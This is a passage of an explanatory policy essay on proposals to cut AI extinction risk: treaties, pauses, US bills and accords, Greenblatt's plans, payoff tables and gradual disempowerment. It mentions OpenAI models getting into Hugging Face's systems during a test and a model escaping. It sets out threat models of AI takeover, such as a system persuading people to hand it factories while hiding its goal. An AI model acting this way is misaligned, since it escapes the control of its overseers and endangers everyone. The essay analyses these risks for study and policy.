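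He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the ground is covered in toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak torch to find it (risk evaluation). They also need to be able to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). A treaty mostly helps them stand still. If they never improve the lamp or the torch, they will be no safer when they start walking again.

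In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for halting progress and "green-lighting" for approving further steps once they are safe enough. MIRI's draft mainly involves red-lighting, while Plan A involves green-lighting for most of its decade. Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints to one long pause, and he thinks the standard at each should be adjustable, for instance if illegal projects are catching up.

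Green-lighting within one country is fairly familiar. A company would show a regulator its argument that its next system is safe, and the regulator would decide whether to approve the system without building any AI itself, much as the US aviation regulator certifies planes without making them. The company's rivals would not see its secrets.

Judging a safety argument is much harder between rival countries. Suppose an American company wants approval from an international body for its next model. To judge the company's safety argument, the body's staff need to understand how the model was trained, and some of them may be working for China. If China has a hidden project, the company's methods could reach that project and help it catch up sooner. American staff would pose the same problem for a Chinese company.

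A law or treaty could refuse to approve anything, but that would leave people with no lawful way to restart. Plan A instead gets rid of the secrets, which makes approval much easier but requires the leading country to give its methods away. This problem would be smaller under MIRI's draft. American and Chinese inspectors would still see code from each other's countries, but developers limited to a list of approved techniques should have fewer secrets to lose.

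### What would end a restriction

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

A treaty that bans superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe would have to define consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. If a consensus only meant that most researchers thought catastrophe was unlikely, there might already have been one in 2023, since most respondents did not put the chance that high. If it meant that every researcher agreed,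 the ban might never end, because Yampolskiy and others think that nobody can control a superintelligence.

The scientists would also need something specific to agree about, such as one design from one developer, with a full record of its tests. They can't sensibly say that superintelligence in general is safe. The words "will be done" cover people as well as machines, because a company in a hurry might skip half of a good training method. A workable rule could have an international panel publish the evidence and then ask independent specialists for their estimates. A hypothetical standard might require 90% of them to put the risk of losing control below a figure that governments had chosen in advance. That would measure only what the specialists believed, and they could all be missing the same mistake.

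Public support is easier to measure but just as hard to define. Superintelligence would put everyone at risk, so a poll of Americans wouldn't settle the matter for people in India or Nigeria. In some countries, people may not feel free to disagree with their government, even in a poll. The wording would also make a big difference, because many people who would say yes to a machine that cures cancer would say no to a 1% chance that everyone dies. A fair poll would mention both, so the scientists would have to report first. It would also need a threshold for approval, and probably more than one round, in case opinion changed after an accident or a major medical advance. Public approval can show that people accept the remaining risk, but not that a system is safe.

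MIRI's draft suggests more practical conditions, including an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world monitors. It doesn't specify how many years or which problems. Either the United States or China could veto a higher limit, so the limits would stay the same if they disagreed about whether the conditions had been met.

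Carlsmith warns against requiring a formal proof or near-total agreement, because other dangers continue while people wait. Once safety research slows enough, another year of waiting can add more risk than it removes, even if many scientists still have doubts. Hidden projects create a similar problem. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

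This is a good reason not to set an impossible standard for lifting a ban, but it does little to justify a low one, because lifting the ban too late is easier to correct than lifting it too early.

### Bills before the US Congress

American lawmakers have mostly proposed green-lighting. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. States could keep stronger laws.

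Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. A power to block dangerous models is useful, but without a standard the regulator would have to decide what "dangerous" means. Barten's treaty leaves the same gap. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is clearer about timing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But a check only at release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

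The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to other people. It comes closest of the three to pacing because the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would instead pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The list of traits serves a similar purpose to MIRI's computing limits, because a ban on superintelligence alone might catch a developer too late. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence'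 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would make existing systems illegal. Some existing models would also exceed the limit in MIRI's draft, but the draft would let people keep using them.

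## Whether a proposal can be adopted and kept

A treaty strict enough to prevent extinction won't do so if no government signs it. Whether a proposal would work if people carried it out is therefore a separate question from whether they will. Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into force today, but that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

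A proposal that will probably fail should not be called a solution yet, but it can still be the best one to work on if a campaign would raise its chance of adoption enough. Suppose a treaty would cut extinction risk by 15 percentage points but has only a 2% chance of adoption, while a modest law would cut it by one point and has a 50% chance. On average, the treaty removes 0.3 points of risk and the law removes 0.5. If a campaign could raise the treaty's chance to 6% or the law's chance to 60%, campaigning for the treaty would remove another 0.6 points on average, while campaigning for the law would remove only another 0.1.

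In Plan A, the AI Futures Project worked hard to explain why China would agree to a deal, but assumed that the United States would. Scott Alexander, who did a little of the writing for the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in its story America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it naturally would.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to quantify how much political will matters. He described five possible worlds (the title leaves out Plan E) that differ in how hard people try to keep AI under control, and estimated how likely each world is and how likely an AI takeover would be in it.

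| Plan | How hard people try | Chance of this world | Takeover risk in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on a slow, controlled transition | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% | 5% |
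| D | A small team inside the company works on safety with limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | Hardly anyone makes an effort | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15% |

Each contribution is the chance of a world multiplied by the takeover risk in that world. The contributions add up to a total takeover risk of about 38%, and more than half of that comes from Plan D, which is roughly how things stand now.

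Now suppose that ten points of probability move from Plan D to Plan C, perhaps because the head of the leading company starts to take the danger more seriously. Plan D's contribution falls by 4.5 points and Plan C's rises by two, so the total falls by 2.5 points. Moving ten points from Plan E to Plan D would cut it by three, but moving ten from Plan B to Plan A would cut it by only 0.6. On these numbers, getting careless developers to make a modest effort is worth more than turning a good American policy into a good treaty. (All of this assumes that changing how hard people try would change the risk by the full difference between the worlds, which a table of conditional estimates cannot show.)

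Better technical methods would help too. If research cut the takeover risk in Plan D from 45% to 40%, the total risk would fall by 2.25 percentage points, nearly as much as if ten points of probability moved from Plan D to Plan C. Greenblatt concluded that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

He has since become less optimistic about Plan A. For the version in *AI 2040*, to which he contributed, he puts the takeover risk at about 19%, compared with 45% for Plan D. Going from D to A would therefore cut the risk by 58%, rather than by 84% as in his earlier estimate. Getting the risk down to 7% would take a nearly ideal Plan A. Putting 19% in the table raises the total by only 0.6 points because he thought Plan A so unlikely. The 19% for Plan A and the 20% for Plan C aren't really comparable, because the Plan C figure comes from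 the older set of estimates.

On the Alignment Forum, charbel raphael pointed out a different weakness in Plan B, which is that China can catch up while the United States uses its lead to work on safety. He asked Anthropic's Claude to redo the estimate to account for this, and Claude raised the takeover risk in Plan B from 13% to about 27%. A chatbot's answer to a leading question isn't much evidence, but the objection is good. In his reply, Greenblatt mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies, which might well work but might also start a much worse conflict. A gentler answer is the argument by Lifland and colleagues that an American slowdown would slow China too.

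### Whether political will is the bottleneck

In 2026, some advocates argued that political will, not research, had become the main bottleneck. They accept that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but they say companies and governments aren't using the measures people already know about. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would get 59%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research used to think that preventing misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks a list of about 40 fairly easy measures might deal with much of it, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find time to implement.

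The evidence about policymakers is patchier. By one count in the summer of 2026, about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people, up from a handful in early 2023. Only about three had introduced legislation on it by then, though several more have since. Of the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, about 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% described the danger in existential terms. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

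The head of one think tank that briefs officials goes further, saying that a large majority of the people who organise AI summits or staff the main international bodies have never had a conversation about these risks. His claim rests on his own meetings, and he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The UN submissions are better evidence, although outside organisations wrote them rather than the officials who make decisions.

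Some officials have also heard the argument and dismissed it, and more briefings from Californians won't change their minds. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said after a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that people in global policy circles consider it slightly impolite to talk about very powerful AI, which they see as an American idea that serves American interests.

Ball also opposes rushing into regulation. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but he expects early rules to lock in mistakes, and he thinks the US government is incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. How convincing this is depends mostly on how likely you think a catastrophe is. A badly drafted law is a minor harm compared with a one in two chance of takeover, but if the chance is one in a thousand, a bad law that lasts for decades could easily do more harm than good.

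Advocacy can also backfire. The AI researcher Richard Ngo warns that when people raise the alarm without a concrete proposal, others may respond by racing or by founding another company like OpenAI. Advocates answer that they now have plenty of concrete proposals. That helps, but a leader who accepts that superintelligence will be enormously powerful without accepting that it is dangerous has a strong reason to go faster. Trump seems to be such a leader. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him calling AI "bigger than the industrial revolution" and describing a race with China in which there is no second place.

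The technical problem may also stay unsolved however long politicians delay AI development. Advocates of delay reply that a harder problem needs more political will. That's true, but it also makes their task harder. A government can plan for a ten-year slowdown. If no method ever appeared, many successive governments would have to keep restricting AI while voters asked why they still didn't have the benefits they had been told to expect, such as cures for cancer.

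Waiting for an accident is an unreliable way to win support for a proposal. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power gained much of their authority after accidents, but an accident tends to persuade people only about the part of the problem that is easiest to see. When Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking, officials in some countries grew more interested in cybersecurity but not in other risks from AI. Persuasion is also slow. In experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so one half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser probably achieves very little.

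### The race as a payoff table

Even a leader who believes in the danger may not want to slow down alone. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race. These invented numbers show how good each result is for them, with the American score first:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows down** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **The United States races** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

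Suppose the United States gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down if China slows down, and 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down if China races. Racing is better for the United States either way. If China faces the same payoffs, both countries race and get 3, when they could both have had 8. Axios described the same prisoner's dilemma among AI companies. A government can resolve it for the companies in its country by ordering all of them to slow down, but nobody can give that order to both the United States and China.

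The table changes if leaders stop believing that the winner would be safe. The value of 10 for winning rests on the assumption that a country which raced ahead alone would stay in control of what it built. If it would probably lose control, winning might be worth only 5. Each country would then want to slow down if the other did (8 is better than 5) but to race if the other raced (3 is better than 1), so its choice would depend on whether it trusted the other to slow down. If *q* is the chance that the other country slows down, slowing down is worth 8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Slowing down is the better choice once *q* is above 40%. Convincing both governments of the danger could therefore help a lot, even if neither came to care more about the other.

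Trump's reasoning fits neither version. When asked in September 2026 about cooperating with China, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" In terms of the table, he seems to think the United States would do very well if both countries raced. If that result were worth 9 to the United States instead of 3, it would prefer racing to the 8 it would get from a deal, and no inspection system would change that preference. The United States would have to become less sure of winning or more worried about the consequences of winning.

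China is behind, so its incentives are different. Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit it. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House that same month while Trump resisted curbs. This is some evidence that the United States is currently the more reluctant of the two. But a country in second place gives up little by urging the country in front to be careful, and China has not yet had to decide whether to let American inspectors into its data centres.

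### What verification and side payments change

Inspection helps because a country that gets caught soon loses its advantage. In the original table, if China discovers in time that the United States is cheating, it races too, and the United States ends up with 3 instead of 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 7*d* on average, where *d* is the chance of getting caught in time. That falls below 8, the value of keeping the deal, once *d* is above about 29%. Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating and still deter it, as long as they work quickly and the other country acts on what they find.

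Alexander thinks they could do much better than 29%. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory. Electricity use and customer records would help trace existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them, and that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. It calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. These are the group's own estimates, and no government has yet tried to hide chips from such a system.

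People also have to judge what the equipment's readings mean. If a data centre uses more power than it declared, somebody has to decide whether that is a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project. A government that badly wants the deal to survive will lean towards calling it a clerical error. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways Plan A could fail includes several cases in which the monitoring works but regulators are too deferential to the companies, or officials approve a risky step because they want to have succeeded.

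Side payments make the deal itself more attractive. If each country received something worth 3 for slowing down, then slowing down would be worth 11, against 10 for racing, when the other country slowed down, and 4 against 3 when the other country raced. This would remove the dilemma, as long as somebody could afford the payments. Under Plan A, smaller countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture more than a necessity, since no other country could do much with AI anyway. He assumes that places like Taiwan, which has some of the most important chip factories, will keep complying. It's harder to see what China could offer the United States if the United States expects to win everything by racing.

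### How an agreement could collapse

Both arms agreements that Alexander cites as warnings ended for political reasons, without inspectors first catching anyone with hidden weapons. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States pulled out under Trump a little more than two years later. An AI treaty could likewise fail because of an unrelated war or an election, even if it had excellent inspectors.

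Unequal gains could also break the deal. Alexander gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they start out equal, after ten years the American economy is about nine times the size of the Chinese one ((2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3). China would have good reason to leave long before that. Plan A would confine the fastest growth to special zones that every country can monitor, so the deal would have to cover factories as well as data centres.

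Any limit on computing power gradually weakens as training gets cheaper. A slowdown that works would reduce the number of alarming incidents, and so remove part of the reason people accepted it.

The AI Futures Project hopes that AI forecasters will convincingly show voters and politicians where each policy would lead. But Charbel Raphael points to climate change, on which governments have had detailed, widely trusted scientific reports for decades and still have not done enough. Good forecasts would probably make a deal easier to defend, but leaders could still ignore them.

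### What had been agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no agreement limiting what AI either of them could build. Within the United States, nearly every measure was voluntary. In June, Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday reports that developers can choose whether to take part, and that Trump had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and CGTN (2026) reports that industry participation in it is voluntary too.

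Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to.

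Even people who welcomed the one-page accord reacted to it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting about them. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could truthfully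 report that a company had met them all even if they were too weak.

An honest audit would still be useful, especially if a future regulator could build on it. But the accord hardly changes companies' incentives. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later, but could keep whatever lead it gained. The government can be much firmer, as it was in June when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline.

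International commitments were weaker still. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, whereas the first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, focused much more on safety. Later in 2026, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that encourages them to regulate lightly and avoid creating new regulators. Creating a global or even a national body for AI safety would go against that advice.

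In talks between Trump and Xi in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The channel would be valuable if a model escaped and each country suspected the other of an attack, but it doesn't make an escape less likely.

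The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the most specific result on television afterwards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These are quite different promises, because a drone choosing its own target is a military decision but not usually a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.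 Even a strict version would not cover civilian laboratories, where most people expect superintelligence to be developed.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Those restrictions are legally binding, unlike the guardrails. They may slow China down, but they don't limit American companies, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. He and Trump can discuss it with Xi again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the leaders are also due to adopt the Carolina Principles.

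## Which dangers a proposal leaves open or makes worse

Even if governments adopt a proposal and keep to it, everyone could still die from a danger it doesn't address. For example, a better way to train AI won't stop a cult from using an obedient system to make a disease. Anyone who claims that a proposal greatly reduces extinction risk should therefore list the main routes to extinction and explain what the proposal does about each.

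Most of the worry is about four routes to extinction. Misaligned AI systems could take over. Someone could deliberately use AI to kill everyone. AI could cause a war or make one deadlier, perhaps because a country attacked a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence. People could also gradually hand over so much of the economy and government that they could no longer protect themselves. FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for American policymakers, covers dangers on the second and third routes, where AI worsens existing threats such as cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons.

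These routes overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into one category. To add up the risks without counting any twice, people have to assign each possible extinction to a single route, such as the one that starts it. Here is an invented example in which a new training method halves the risk from misalignment:

| Route to extinction | Risk before | Risk after |
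|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 12 points | 6 points |
| Deliberate misuse | 4 points | 4 points |
| War | 1 point | 1 point |
| Gradual loss of influence | 3 points | 3 points |
| Total | 20 points | 14 points |

The method's supporters could truthfully say that it halves the risk from misalignment, but it cuts the total risk by only 30%, from 20 points to 14. Even a method that eliminated the risk from misalignment would leave eight points from the other three routes. The true total would also be slightly above 14, because people who escape one danger still face the others. If the futures that the method saves are as exposed to the other three routes as the rest, about half a point of the six saved would still end in extinction.

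The same list can show what different proposals cover:

| Route | Better alignment | Filters that stop AI helping with weapons | A halt to training stronger models | Vaccines and disease monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | No | Yes, while it lasts | Only if the AI uses disease |
| Misuse | No | Partly | Only for models nobody has built yet | Partly |
| War | Mostly not | Mostly not | Could help or hurt | Mostly not |
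| Gradual loss of influence | Not alone | No | Slows it | No |

The halt "could help or hurt" the chances of avoiding war. It removes one reason for a country to attack a rival, but creates another if the country suspects that rival of cheating.

Measures can also act at different points along a route to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which AI does something harmful, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe and the survivors fail to recover. Measures near the end of the chain can cover several routes. Remote food stores would help survivors of a war or an engineered disease, whoever started it, but would be little use against a superintelligence that searched for the survivors.

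### RAND's study of three ways to kill everyone

Some people think the true total is close to zero because it is so hard to kill everybody. In 2025 a team of three at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested that idea. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", and they tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario involving nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

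They thought nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. If an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Billions could die, but some people would probably survive.

A pandemic was more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of diseases that was almost 100% lethal. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

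The most worrying result was that a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet too hot to live on. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. According to The Sociable, the team called the danger from the stronger gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they couldn't see quite how AI would help to cause it.

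Vermeer thinks none of this could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support after society collapsed. He thinks somebody could conceivably build such a system, perhaps unintentionally.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch for new diseases, which would lower extinction risk whether or not AI was involved. Those are good suggestions, but the study can't show that a shutdown would be a mistake, because the team estimated neither the benefits of AI nor the chance that an AI system would try to kill everyone.

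Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone to win. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. It argues that once AI systems controlled the world, they could kill the remaining people by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory adds that RAND looked at only three methods, and a superintelligence might find another.

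Readers complained that this reply shifted the argument from extinction to loss of control and gave no concrete example. They have a point, but the Observatory is right that conquest requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. RAND's findings are more useful for judging misuse, where a terrorist group would have to kill everyone while governments fought back, than for judging what would happen after a takeover. They also support a low risk estimate for accidental nuclear war.

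### The argument from physical bottlenecks

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, November 2026) makes a related argument. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but complains that people who predict extinction write tens of thousands of words about computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. His main example is *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030 because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

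Kaveh thinks such stories wrongly treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the better player can always find a way to win. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He also thinks nobody could prepare a simultaneous worldwide attack unnoticed.

This argument is stronger against extinction by 2030 than against extinction at any time. In the discussion of the Observatory's reply to RAND, one commenter had already pointed out that AI systems in control of the world would have no need to hurry. They might not have to hide the construction either. If people trusted the systems, they would pay for the factories and help build them, and might notice the danger only when the machines no longer needed human help.

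But Kaveh's argument does suggest where people could intervene. While AI systems still depend on mines, ports and power stations run by people, the people running them might notice something wrong and cut off supplies. A proposal that keeps people in charge of some of those places would make a takeover harder even if alignment failed.

### Gradual disempowerment

The last route does not require any AI system to seize power. Kulveit et al. (2025) called this danger "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government. AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. It produces more and more of the culture that people consume, and may learn to exploit their weaknesses. Eventually it runs much of the government, which works efficiently but leaves citizens with little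 say. Each loss makes the others harder to resist.

According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people may be unable to afford what they need to survive if AI displaces them from every paid job.

Alignment alone would not prevent most people from losing the power to bargain. Suppose every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. One company asks its AI to cut costs and replaces its staff, so its rivals have to do the same or go out of business. The government then no longer depends on workers for taxes, and has less reason to care what they want.

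Something similar could begin well before AI can work entirely alone. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants, and that if those teams are more efficient but their work is further from what people value, important work will drift away from what people value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people lose control, unless there are shared ways to check AI's work and somebody is liable when it goes wrong.

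The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the companies and receive the profits, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. If people have most of the money, they also decide which films and books succeed. It is hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if each had a truthful superintelligent adviser to warn them, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The essay accepts that most people could lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials. But it guesses that everyone losing influence even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

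Defenders of the original argument reply that the interests of companies and states can differ from those of the people in them. An AI system that serves a company may not serve any particular person in it, including the chief executive. The board can replace a chief executive with someone willing to delegate more to AI. This reply makes it more plausible that even powerful people would lose influence, but it doesn't explain why they would all let themselves die.

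Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He says the scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem and none that slows it, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. This is a strong objection to any prediction of a smooth decline. But some kinds of resistance work only early on. For example, a strike achieves little once machines can do the strikers' jobs.

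The critics' point about elites matters a lot for extinction risk, because humanity is not extinct if a few thousand owners survive, however badly everyone else has fared. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a bigger part of the risk of existential catastrophe than of the risk of extinction. Its remedies are mostly political, such as spreading ownership, taxing AI profits and protecting votes while citizens still have the power to insist on them.

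### Layers of protection that fail together

Because no single measure covers everything, most safety plans rely on several layers. To make a weapon with an AI system's help, a terrorist might have to get past the model's refusals, a filter that checks its answers and a laboratory supplier that screens orders. If each layer fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

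Now add a 5% chance of something that defeats all three at once. The chance that they all fail becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

That is about fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth independent layer that also failed 10% of the time would lower the total only to about 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 2.6%.

Looking for causes that could make several safeguards fail together may be more useful than adding another safeguard. Grey and Segerie list several "risk amplifiers" that affect every kind of AI risk, including race dynamics, corporate indifference and failures of coordination. A company in a race might shorten its tests, loosen its filters and cut its monitoring team at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that prevention and recovery may also depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.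 A cyberattack that disabled a country's emergency communications could make it harder both to stop a disaster and to help survivors.

Vermeer's four requirements can mislead in the same way. An AI system that lacked any one of them would fail, but they aren't four separate chances to stop it, because a system that was extremely good at persuasion could talk people into giving it factories and robots, and so gain two of the other three.

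### Safety work that speeds up AI, and caution that helps rivals

A proposal can also block one route to extinction while making another more dangerous. In the invented example, a proposal that removed six points of misalignment risk but added seven points elsewhere would increase the total risk.

Safety research can speed up AI development because a model that reliably does what people want is easier to sell. The best-known case is training with human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI safer. It helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which is also when they do much of their alignment work.

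But companies had good commercial reasons to invent something similar anyway, so safety researchers may have brought ChatGPT forward only a little. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that people worried about safety should give up on technical research and only try to slow AI down. Some research is also much less likely to speed up AI development. For example, a better way to catch a deceptive model adds less to a product than a way to make a model work unsupervised for days.

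Slowing down has the opposite problem, since less careful developers may take the lead. Carlsmith gives an example in which extinction risk is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will race whatever you do, stopping raises the risk from 50% to 60%. If stopping makes the rival slow down too with probability *p*, the risk in percent is 10*p* + 60(1 − *p*). This is below 50 when *p* is more than 20%, so on these numbers stopping can be worth it even if the rival probably won't follow.

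That counts only extinction. Carlsmith also worries about giving up ground to authoritarian governments, and someone who shares that worry would want better odds. The best evidence that rivals could take over is how close they are. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped. A leading company can avoid being overtaken by slowing down only while its lead lasts, but that may not give it much time.

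### A sudden jump when a pause ends

During a pause, chips and ideas can accumulate. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling to a third of the previous year's level, the same chips would be 81 times as effective after four years (3<sup>4</sup>). Developers could use all of that progress at once when the pause ended. Without the pause, the progress would have arrived in smaller steps, and people would have had some chance to learn from each one.

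No country has paused AI development, so this is an extrapolation. It probably overstates the jump, because a pause would slow research and investment too. Governments could also raise the limits in stages, but only if they are still in control when the pause ends. If a treaty collapsed, developers might restart at full speed, so a proposal for a long pause should explain what would happen if the pause ended early.

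### Concentrated power

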